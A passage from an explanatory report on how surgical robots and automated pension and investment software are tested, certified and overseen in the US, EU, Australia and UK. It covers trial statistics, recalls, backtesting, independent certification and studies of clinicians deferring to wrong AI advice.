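In human-factors tests, typical users work with the device in simulated conditions while observers record their mistakes. A test of the clipping robot would mainly need to check whether surgeons notice a badly placed clip and stop the robot in time. FDA guidance suggests at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A test with 15 surgeons has a 79% chance of revealing the problem if one surgeon in ten would miss the bad clip, but only a 14% chance if one in a hundred would. Such tests are therefore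 much better at finding common design faults than rare lapses, and surgeons are probably more alert than usual when they know they are being watched.

Only clinical studies provide direct evidence about patients. Before testing a high-risk device on people, a company needs the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption, and an ethics board's approval. Even a good study may cover only expert surgeons, straightforward cases and a few months of follow-up. Monogram's knee trial followed patients for three months, which was long enough to detect infections but not implants that wear out early.

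Surgeons and trial specialists designed the IDEAL framework, published in 2009, for techniques that keep changing while people learn them. A randomised trial that starts too early tests an immature version, and one that starts too late may find that surgeons have already made up their minds. The framework has four stages, with a preclinical stage that its developers later added for devices:

- **Idea:** a surgeon uses the technique on one patient or a few.
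- **Development and exploration:** a small team first refines the technique and reports every change and every patient. More surgeons then try it, so that researchers can measure how long it takes to learn and agree on what a trial should compare.
- **Assessment:** researchers compare the technique with standard surgery, preferably in a randomised trial.
- **Long-term study:** registries track late and rare harms.

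IDEAL is voluntary, and a device can get 510(k) clearance without going through these stages. The framework suits a learning robot well, though a large software update may require returning to an earlier stage.

Regulators also have to choose which outcome matters. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) objected that the FDA had switched from clearing surgical robots as general tools to clearing them for specific uses. In their view, the agency was treating robots almost like therapies responsible for long-term results. A patient-safety group makes the opposite complaint in *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (congress.wiki, 2026). It is petitioning the FDA to remove a type of mastectomy from the da Vinci SP's cleared uses until long-term cancer data exist.

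Shapiro and Mullen's argument is reasonable when the surgeon makes every decision, because the cancer may return for reasons unrelated to the instrument. It weakens as the machine takes over decisions, because if a robot chose how much tissue to remove, the rate at which cancer returned would depend partly on the robot's choices.

### How many successes are enough?

If a robot fails with probability p in each operation, and one operation doesn't affect the next, the probability that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. A long run of successes would be unlikely if p were large, so such a run lets testers estimate an upper limit on p.

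Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit on the failure rate, p, at the value that would produce n successes in a row only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives this 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For eight successes, the bound is 31%, so a robot that failed in almost a third of operations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing eight in a row. The true rate may be far lower, but eight operations are too few to establish that.

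| Successes in a row, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 998 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 operations, dividing 3 by the number of operations gives nearly the same answer. The 0.3% row matches a commonly quoted estimate that surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. To show that a robot does no worse on this one complication, a manufacturer would need about 1,000 operations without any such injuries.

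The requirement is hard to meet even for a good robot. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 operations if none fail, but 473 if one does. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the target, would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 operations. A manufacturer might be tempted to decide afterwards that the failure didn't count, so failure has to be defined before the trial.

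The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. The dental robot Yakebot placed 36 implants in six patients, and none of the operations reverted to conventional surgery. Implants in one jaw share a scan and a setup, so they aren't independent trials. The upper bound on the rate of reverting is 39% if each patient counts as one trial, compared with 8% if each implant does.

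Software updates cause a different problem. Suppose a robot completes 150 operations without a failure, receives an update and completes another 149 without a failure. The combined 299 operations support a failure rate below 1% only if both versions fail equally often. Each version's own record supports only a rate below about 2%. Engineers may have good reasons to think the update is harmless, and tests on recorded images can support them, but the number of operations cannot show that it is. Showing that an update is harmless is harder for a learned program, because retraining it to fix one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere.

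A robot with a perfect trial record may still fail dangerously on unusual anatomy. If one patient in 500 has ducts in an arrangement that the robot always misreads, a trial of 299 patients has a 55% chance of including no such patient, so the robot would more likely than not pass. The bound of 1% would still be correct for the average risk, but a patient with that arrangement would face a risk of 100%. If the trial excluded difficult cases, as early trials often do, its result wouldn't apply to them. More operations would reveal failures on rare anatomy slowly, and a bench test that deliberately includes such anatomy could reveal them faster.

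### Changes, injuries and recalls after sale

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it obtain permission in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then release changes that stay within the plan. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) traces the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

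A plan for the camera robot might allow retraining for a new camera, as long as the software still finds the instruments in 98% of a fixed set of test images. The plan could not allow the robot to start cutting, because that would change its intended use. Advance permission makes the update legal, but the new version still starts with no operations of its own to provide statistical evidence.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days of learning of it. The same applies to malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but individual surgeons usually report by choice.

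*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) covers 10,624 adverse event reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. These figures come from robots that surgeons controlled. They can't be turned into a reliable failure rate because many events go unreported, and a report of a death doesn't establish that the robot caused it. An autonomous robot could at least log every image and movement, which would make its errors easier to reconstruct.

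If a device proves faulty, the company may recall it, usually voluntarily. A recall may mean removing the device from hospitals, but for software it often means an update or a warning. The FDA also sorts recalls into classes, but in the opposite order from devices, so a Class I recall is the most serious.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found 182 recalls, which affected 60 of the devices (about 6%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

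Early recalls suggest that some devices already had faults when the FDA authorised them, and that better tests could have found those faults. The researchers linked recalls to missing clinical validation, which fits this explanation. However, the number of recalls also depends on how widely a device sells and how hard its manufacturer looks for faults, so a device without recalls may simply have few users. Most authorised AI devices analyse medical images, so the 6% figure shouldn't be applied to surgical robots.

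The FDA is still looking for better ways to measure how AI devices perform in use. Malek reports that in September 2025 the agency asked the public for practical methods, including ones for generative AI.

### The FDA's proposals of 2026

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. The topics in the 50-page document include delays between the surgeon's command and the robot's movement, control of the instruments, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It is apparently the first formal guidance on these devices from the FDA's device centre, more than 30 years after a robot first assisted in a US hip replacement (Medmarc, 2026, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*).

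The draft excludes autonomous robots and robots whose surgeon sits outside the operating room, though the FDA thinks some of its advice may be relevant to both. This fits the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, which describes robotically assisted devices as tools that let a surgeon control and move instruments. But the boundary between supervised and autonomous robots is unclear. According to Medmarc, the draft covers systems under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision", and a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches is supervised but also autonomous during the milling.

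Commenters on the FDA's guidance for robotic surgery devices mostly asked for looser requirements. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers about animal tests and simulation. Targeted News Service reports that AdvaMed, the device manufacturers' association, urged the FDA in a letter of 23 November to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive. The questions about simulation will matter even more for autonomous robots, because few manufacturers could afford 1,000 operations on animals or people for every version of their software.

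The FDA had taken up autonomy more directly in August, in a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper in detail, though Innolitics helps companies get such devices authorised and would gain from lighter rules. The FDA proposes grading each function on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, rising from giving information to directing someone to act, then acting under supervision, then acting alone. The other measures the consequence of a wrong output, from limited to severe.

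For example, software that independently prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because an error in the stroke treatment could kill. The camera robot would rank fairly low on the same scales, while the clipping robot would rank near the top on consequence however closely a surgeon supervised it. Separating the two scales avoids a weakness of the six autonomy levels, which don't measure danger.

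The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Covington points out that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each position on the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. A manufacturer could therefore place its robot on the grid and still not know whether it needs a clinical trial.

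The paper also proposes a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. The device would first undergo standard tests in ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within its intended role, admitting uncertainty and performing equally well for different groups of patients. One area, for AI that carries out several steps by itself, covers whether the system detects when a tool has failed and whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible action, such as cutting a duct. Graders, including any AI graders, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

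The next stage would confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five methods, from least to most demanding: running the device on past cases, running it silently alongside real care, testing it with actors who play patients, having clinicians judge its work on real cases, and studying it prospectively in patients. The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study.

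These methods suit a chatbot better than a surgical robot. An actor can describe chest pain to a chatbot, but a surgical robot needs tissue to operate on. Silent running could show where the robot would have placed a clip while the surgeon operated. But once the surgeon does something else, the images that follow show the results of the surgeon's action, so the test can't show whether the robot would have recovered from its own mistake. A robot that cuts by itself would probably still need the prospective study.

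The most disputed idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering this. Innolitics strongly favours it, arguing that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted.

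The statistics partly support the argument, since a widely used robot would pass 299 operations soon after launch, and its use could reveal problems that no affordable trial would. But monitoring detects a failure only after it happens. That may be acceptable for a program that drafts advice for a doctor to check, but it is much less acceptable for one that performs surgery, because the missing evidence would come from injuries to the first patients. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for extending a trial to a thousand operations than for running the first hundred.

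Many devices will also depend on a general model from another company, which may update it without asking the device manufacturer. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes a possible voluntary file in which model developers would give the FDA confidential information about their models. The device manufacturer would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

A robot that learned to cut could be covered by neither of these documents. The September draft excludes it if it is autonomous, and the August paper covers it only if its software counts as generative AI. The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely controlled robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. The workshop's purpose was to deepen the agency's understanding and exchange ideas, according to the FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities*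 (2026), and Medmarc adds that the programme included basic terminology. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

None of this work, including the workshop, sets binding rules. Those are in statutes, regulations and the special controls for particular types of device. The September document is a draft, and even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the August paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

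Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's priorities for the year to September 2027 include final guidance on surgical robots and on AI devices over their lifetime, and draft guidance on generative AI. Until that guidance is issued, the FDA can decide case by case. In December 2025, for example, it cleared UpDoc, a product with a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise.

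### Europe's device law and AI Act

In the EU, surgical robots go to notified bodies, independent organisations that member states appoint to assess devices, rather than to a single authorising agency. Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer applies to a notified body for any device above class I, the lowest of four risk classes. Every device needs a clinical evaluation, which may use published studies or data from an equivalent device, whereas many US 510(k) submissions need no clinical data.

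European law also deals with autonomy more explicitly. One rule puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient, and the rule gives closed-loop systems as an example. It could well cover a robot that identified a diseased area and then removed it based on its own finding, but it would not cover one that only follows the surgeon's hands. It is less clear whether recognising a healthy duct counts as diagnosis.

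The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that applies across all sectors, adds a second classification. AI counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. This covers most surgical AI, because a notified body must assess medical devices above class I. The developer must manage risks, check the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

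The Act also lists high-risk uses outside product law. In finance, these include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, but not investment advice. A chatbot that advises on pension withdrawals must generally disclose to customers that it is AI, but it doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements that apply to a surgical robot.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of those duties would not apply directly. It argued that device law already imposes many similar requirements, which is true for risk management but less obviously true for training data. No comparable product law covers investment software.

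## Who checks the software that manages a pension?

Financial regulators mostly authorise firms, not algorithms, so a firm has to check its own pension software. The regulator may review those checks later, often after something has gone wrong.

In the United States, investment advisers generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. They owe their clients a fiduciary duty whether a person or a program produces the advice. Klass and Perelman argue in *The Transformation of Investment Advice* (2018) that this duty is flexible enough to cover robo-advisers without special rules. SEC staff guidance from 2017 suggests that robo-advisers test their code before use and periodically afterwards, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests.

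US law doesn't fix how much an adviser must find out about a client either. In 1994 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required advisers to ask about each client's finances, experience and objectives, but never adopted it. Klass and Perelman think the information only has to suit the service. A full financial plan might require details of debts and insurance, while a program that invests a single account might not, and advisers can narrow the service by contract. This is reasonable for a saver who just wants a cheap portfolio, but it also lets the firm choose the standard its software has to meet. A program that doesn't collect information about debts could pass all of the firm's tests and still recommend shares to someone with a large credit card balance.

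### The guidance for banks

The fullest US account of how to check a financial model was written for banks. The standard text was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until April 2026, when three bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validation under the new guidance includes examining a model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with what actually happened, and monitoring it in use. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed.

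Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. Under the guidance, an urgent business need may justify using the model first, with limits on its use or closer monitoring until validation is finished. A company could not use an urgent business need to justify selling a surgical robot before validating it.

The guidance is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover independent advisers or pension plans. However, such a bank could apply it to models it uses for customers' retirement accounts. The guidance isn't binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

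The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, generative AI and agentic AI. A program that pays a retiree 5% of their savings each year may therefore be too simple to count as a model, and a chatbot that recommends the 5% is excluded as too novel. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

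### Checking the data, the code and the assumptions

A robo-adviser could follow the same principles voluntarily. It would start with the data, such as prices, balances, fund charges and dates of birth. If a default fund shifts savers into bonds as they age, one wrong digit in a date of birth could move someone out of shares ten years too early.

The next step is to check the code. In the earlier rebalancing example, the program had to sell £4,800 of shares after an £80,000 account grew to £92,000. If a programmer mistakenly used the old balance, the program would aim for £48,000 in shares instead of £55,200, and sell £12,000. One test account with an answer worked out by hand would expose the fault in seconds. For more complicated calculations, a second team can write its own version and compare the two on thousands of accounts, although both versions will be wrong if the specification is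 wrong.

Independent validation is meant to catch errors in the specification. Someone who didn't build the model examines whether its assumptions make sense and how much the results depend on them. For example, if the earlier retiree withdraws £15,000 a year, the savings last almost 26 years if they grow 2% a year faster than prices, but 20 years if they only keep pace with prices. The program's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but a validator might reasonably object to showing the retiree only the longer figure.

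Validation is harder when a firm buys its model, because the supplier may keep the code and data secret. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to understand how a purchased model works and to monitor its results. It also advises them to consider their models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

### Backtesting

A backtest applies an investment rule to past data to see how it would have performed. It can reveal that a supposedly cautious portfolio would have lost 40% in 2008. It can also make a useless rule look excellent through overfitting, which happens when developers adjust or select a rule to match past data and end up matching chance patterns that won't recur.

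Suppose a firm tests 100 trading rules on ten years of prices, and none has a real advantage over the market. Each rule's yearly return differs from the market's with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 percentage points. Averaging over ten years reduces the spread to 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. If the rules are independent, the best of the 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Luck alone will therefore make the best rule appear to have beaten the market by about 4 points a year.

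The usual remedy is to hold back some of the data, choose a rule using the rest, and test that rule once on the held-back data. A rule that looked best only by luck would, on average, lose its advantage in that test. But if the developers try another rule after each disappointing result, they gradually fit their rules to the held-back data too. A validator therefore has to find out how many rules the team tried, as well as how well the chosen one did.

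Pension software is also hard to test against history, because a century of market data contains only four separate 25-year periods. A firm can simulate thousands more, but the results depend on the returns it assumes. Backtests may also overstate returns if their data cover only companies that still exist, because they leave out losses from companies that went bankrupt.

### Simulated clients

Testers can also invent savers and see what the software recommends for them. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, reported such a test of managed accounts in 401(k) plans, the main type of US workplace savings plan. In a managed account, the provider decides how to invest each member's money.

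Seven providers submitted allocations for hypothetical members of the same plan. GAO published four of the allocations for a 30-year-old. Three providers put 10% to 12% of the money in bond funds and kept nothing in cash. The fourth put 40% in a money market fund, which is close to cash, and 10% in bonds. If shares did well over the next 35 years, a saver with that allocation could retire with far less than the others.

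The providers also received extra facts about some of the savers, such as their attitude to risk and their spouse's assets. For a 57-year-old, these facts changed the allocation at four of the seven providers. Fees ranged from 0.08% to 1%, and across most of the providers GAO found little relationship between how much they charged and how far they personalised the allocation. Few real members would have noticed, because at most providers that offered personalisation, fewer than a third of members supplied the extra information.

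Competent advisers disagree about risk, so differences between providers' advice don't establish which provider is wrong. Testers can get a clearer answer by changing one fact at a time, choosing facts that should move the advice in a known direction. If they add £20,000 of credit card debt to a saver's profile, for example, the software shouldn't recommend more shares.

Testing on simulated clients is much cheaper than testing on operations. As in surgery, 299 passes without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, provided the simulated savers are a random sample of the firm's likely customers. A robot's manufacturer might need years to collect 299 operations, while a firm could test its robo-adviser on 299 simulated savers in about an hour, but it would first have to decide what counts as a failure, which is harder.

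### Watching for drift

A model can pass all these tests and still become less reliable later, a problem engineers call drift. One that assumes bonds rise when shares fall would have been wrong in 2022, when both fell. Customers can change too. A questionnaire designed for people in their forties may work badly once the firm starts advertising to retirees.

Firms can often detect drift from the model's inputs and recommendations, without waiting for investment returns. Suppose 20% of new customers normally get the highest risk score and 1,000 people join each month. The monthly figure would usually vary by chance between about 17.5% and 22.5%. If it jumped to 35%, the firm would know within a month that something had changed, perhaps the type of customer or the wording of a question.

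Outcome testing measures what happens to customers after they follow the advice. A firm might check whether retirees receive the income they planned, whether people sell after a market fall, and whether any group pays more or fares worse. In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to monitor customers' outcomes since 2023. Savers probably care most about their investment return, but it is one of the slowest outcomes to reveal a fault.

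### Why a poor investment rule can go unnoticed for decades

A saver who invested £100,000 for 25 years would have about £339,000 at a 5% annual return and about £267,000 at 4%. A software fault that lowered the return from 5% to 4% would cost this saver about £72,000.

The fault is hard to see because returns vary so much. Suppose a suitable benchmark, such as a standard mix of shares and bonds, earns on average one percentage point a year more than the software, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 5 points. The software would still beat the benchmark in about 42% of years by luck.

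Averaging over more years reduces the effect of luck. After T years, the uncertainty in the average gap, known as its standard error, is 5/√T points. By the usual 95% standard, an analyst concludes that the shortfall is real once the average gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a gap of one point, that takes

T = (1.96 × 5 / 1)² ≈ 96 years.

Even after 96 years, the analyst would have only an even chance of detecting the fault, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below one point as above it. An 80% chance would take about 196 years. When the saver retires after 25 years, the chance is about 17%.

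Checking returns every month instead of every year doesn't help, because monthly returns are noisier relative to the gap. Adding clients doesn't help either if they all hold the same portfolio. Even 100,000 of them would get the same return before individual charges, so a year of their results is still one observation. If their portfolios differ a little and the gaps have a correlation of 0.9, an unlimited number of clients would shorten the 96 years only to about 86. In surgery, 1,000 operations on different patients provide a great deal of evidence even if they all take place in one year.

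A shortfall is easier to detect against a closer benchmark. An index fund is supposed to copy a list of shares, so its return should stay near the list's. If the gap between them had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same one-point shortfall would take about four years to detect. But no benchmark can show as quickly whether a particular saver should have had 60% in shares or 80%.

### Errors that other tests find sooner

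If a fee takes the missing percentage point of return each year, anyone can find it immediately by adding up the charges. It is therefore worth checking for the causes of poor returns before the returns themselves are known.

| Error | Example | Test | When the test can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding fault | The program sells £12,000 of shares instead of £4,800 | Recalculate test accounts by hand or with a second program | Before launch |
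| Wrong data | The platform has the wrong date of birth for a saver | Compare the platform's records with the employer's | Before launch and at each update |
| Unsuitable allocation | Someone about to retire gets a portfolio of 100% shares | Run simulated clients | Before launch |
| Hidden fee | A fund takes 1% a year that the saver doesn't see | Add up every charge and compare similar funds | Before launch |
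| Biased recommendation | The software favours funds that pay the firm more | Change only the payments and see whether the advice changes | Before launch |
| Drift | The share of customers with the top risk score jumps | Monitor scores and recommendations | Within weeks or months |
| Slightly poor investment rule | Savers earn 4% instead of 5% | Compare returns with a benchmark | After decades, if ever |

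The firm can run nearly all of these tests itself. An outside examiner is most useful for finding a fee or bias that the firm profits from, because the firm has a reason not to look hard for it.

### The US rule that requires an outside expert

The main exception to self-checking is a US pension regulation, the Department of Labor's *29 CFR 2550.408g-1*. US pension law generally prohibits advisers from giving advice that affects their own pay. GAO's *401(K) Plans*, a 2011 report on conflicts of interest, cites an estimate from someone in the industry that a provider could earn $6,000 to $9,000 from selling a saver an individual retirement account (IRA), compared with $50 to $100 if the saver invested the same money in a fund within the plan.

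In 2006, Congress created an exemption that lets an adviser with a conflict of interest give advice to savers. Either the adviser's pay must not depend on which investment the saver picks, or all the advice must come from a computer model that an independent expert has certified. The current regulation took effect in December 2011.

The expert who certifies the model needs suitable technical training or experience, but the regulation requires no licence or exam. The expert may not have developed the model or have a material affiliation or contract with the adviser. The adviser selects the expert and has a fiduciary duty to choose well.

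Before the adviser uses the model, the expert must certify in writing that it:

- applies generally accepted investment theories that take account of the past risks and returns of different types of asset;
- takes account of fees and gives appropriate weight to the factors it uses to estimate future returns;
- requests, and uses if the saver provides them, facts such as age, planned retirement date, attitude to risk, other assets and preferences;
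- builds portfolios from the plan's investments by objective criteria;
- doesn't inappropriately favour investments that belong to the adviser or pay it more;
- considers all the plan's investments, except annuities that the adviser describes separately and anything the saver asks to leave out.

The expert must also explain in the certificate how they tested the model and disclose any limits placed on the work. They don't have to show that savers who follow the advice end up with more money. That would take a long time to establish, so it is sensible to concentrate on fees, bias and design.

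Bias can still be hard to find. Some people in the industry told GAO that a provider could steer savers towards more expensive managed accounts if its model omitted target-date funds, which shift from shares to bonds as retirement approaches. The final regulation, issued later that year, requires the model to consider all the plan's investments, so an expert should catch this omission. A model that includes target-date funds but slightly underestimates their future returns would be harder to catch.

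If the adviser changes the model in a way that may affect whether the model meets the criteria, the adviser needs a new certificate before using the new version. The regulation sets no fixed interval for recertification. This works well for software that changes once or twice a year. If a model retrained itself every week, someone, presumably working for the adviser, would have to decide each week whether the change might require a new certificate.

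The adviser must also hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the arrangement and the advice complied with the regulation. The auditor then has 60 days after the audit to report to the adviser and the person who authorised the service for the plan. If the audit finds a breach involving IRAs, the adviser must send the report to the Department of Labor within 30 days.

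Auditors may work from a sample. In a paperwork estimate, the Department of Labor's *Statutory Exemption for the Provision of Investment Advice to Participants and Beneficiaries* assumes they check about 1% of savers, or roughly 28 per firm. If an error affects one saver in ten, a random sample of 28 has a 95% chance of including someone affected. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance falls to 25%. Auditors could improve their chances by testing the model on simulated clients with unusual circumstances.

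### What certification leaves out

The certified route covers only advice. Any purchase or sale must happen "solely at the direction of the recipient", so the saver has to approve it. A robo-adviser that rebalances accounts by itself, as many do, can't rely on this exemption for those trades. The criteria deal with choosing investments, so a model could meet all of them without anyone examining how much a retiree should withdraw each year.

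GAO describes two other ways to offer computer advice in a workplace plan, neither of which requires certification or an annual audit. The employer can hire an advice firm that has no stake in the investments it recommends, or a provider with a conflict of interest can pay an independent expert to build and maintain the model, an arrangement the Labor Department accepted in 2001. Certification is for providers that have a conflict and want to use their own model. Because the requirement depends on who profits from the advice, an independent firm's model could give bad advice to many savers without needing a certificate.

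PTE 2020-02, a broader exemption for advisers with conflicts of interest, is mostly closed to robo-advisers. The Department of Labor (2026) republished the exemption's original text in March after litigation over a later rule. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that it excludes advice "generated solely by an interactive website". A service that adds a conversation with a human adviser may therefore qualify, so a firm could avoid outside certification this way even if the adviser never examines the model.

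Nobody seems to know how many firms use the certified route. The Department of Labor estimates that 8,938 advisory firms and 125,505 plans use the exemption, and that about 3 million plan members and 21.7 million IRA holders seek advice under it. But the department calculated the number of firms by assuming, based on industry feedback, that half of all eligible firms take part. The estimate also doesn't separate firms with certified models from those that qualify through level fees. Firms normally keep their certificates and audit reports instead of filing them with the government, so the department can't simply count them.

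The same estimate assumes that just six companies produce the models. If so, each supplies about 1,500 firms on average, and one expert's mistake could affect savers at many of them. Mills worries about the same concentration among AI suppliers in general.

At least some firms have used the route. DALBAR's *LPL Financial Use of Morningstar Retirement Manager for its Employee Advice Solution* (2013) is a certification report on a model from Morningstar, an investment research company, as used by the broker LPL Financial. It covers the findings on the model, fees and business affiliations. DALBAR says on its marketing page that its certifications date back to 2009. How often such experts refuse to certify a model would be more informative, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish that. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still included the rule in August 2026.

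### Australia and the UK

Australia's guidance applies to more robo-advisers but relies less on outsiders. Regulatory Guide 255, which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission published in 2016, covers licensed firms that give automated advice to ordinary investors, whether or not those firms have a conflict of interest.

Under the guide, a firm should have at least one person who understands the rules and risks behind its algorithms, even if that person can't write the code. The firm should document its test plans, test cases, results and repairs, and be able to reconstruct past changes to an algorithm. Staff should regularly review samples of the advice, and the firm should be able to suspend the service if it finds an error.

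These expectations would help an investigator find out when an error began and whom it affected. A US certificate provides less detail on day-to-day changes, but the person who writes it can't have built the model or have close business ties to the adviser. Under the Australian guide, the people who test and review the advice can all work for the firm that sells it. It would be reasonable to combine internal records of every change with an outside expert's review of the riskiest parts.

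The UK's FCA helps firms test their AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox provides computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing, which began in late 2025, is for firms close to using a system with real customers. These firms discuss with FCA staff how to evaluate the system and what could go wrong, and the FCA learns how AI behaves in practice.

A firm that uses either service remains responsible for its system, and taking part doesn't count as approval. A pension provider could get useful advice on its withdrawal software from AI Live Testing, for example on which simulated retirees to include. But a few months of live use can't reveal whether the withdrawal rate is slightly too high, so a firm's participation doesn't prove to savers that its software works. Firms also choose whether to apply, so the services may mostly attract those that already test carefully.

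## Does a human who signs off catch the machine's errors?

Tests never find every fault before launch, so hospitals and financial firms usually have a person approve the machine's decisions. This seems sound because the person may have information the machine lacks, for example that a patient has stopped eating or that a retiree is about to sell a house. They can also stop a bad decision before it takes effect, and they have to explain it if it goes wrong anyway.

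In a letter about an AI that renews prescriptions in Utah, the American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. A doctor who knows the patient might well notice such a problem, but to do so they need their own information, enough time, and the willingness to disagree with a machine that is usually right.

### Clinicians who get wrong advice

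*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

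The researchers invented the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably never reach a hospital. The result isn't necessarily too pessimistic, though, because a radiologist whose software is almost always right may be less prepared for its next error. People miss rare things more often than common ones. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

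*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a similar effect in treatment decisions. When 125 clinicians received inaccurate AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure, they made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, significantly less often than clinicians without AI. With the inaccurate predictions, they gave more unnecessary treatment and missed more patients who needed treatment.

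Another 134 clinicians used a version that could abstain from making a prediction. Their accuracy was 55%, though the uncertainty around both figures is wide. When the AI abstained, clinicians were more likely to fail to treat a patient who needed it, perhaps because the abstention reassured them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped a great deal but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

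Showing people the machine's reasoning hasn't reliably helped them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a biased answer did no better after reading how the model reached it.

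Wrong advice may mislead a reviewer whether it comes from a person or a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. If bad advice from people is also a problem, a hospital can't solve it just by telling doctors to be suspicious of computers.

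### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can also reject good decisions, and this matters more as the machine improves. Let the machine err at rate e. The reviewer catches a share c of its errors and wrongly changes a share f of its sound decisions. Review then lowers the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

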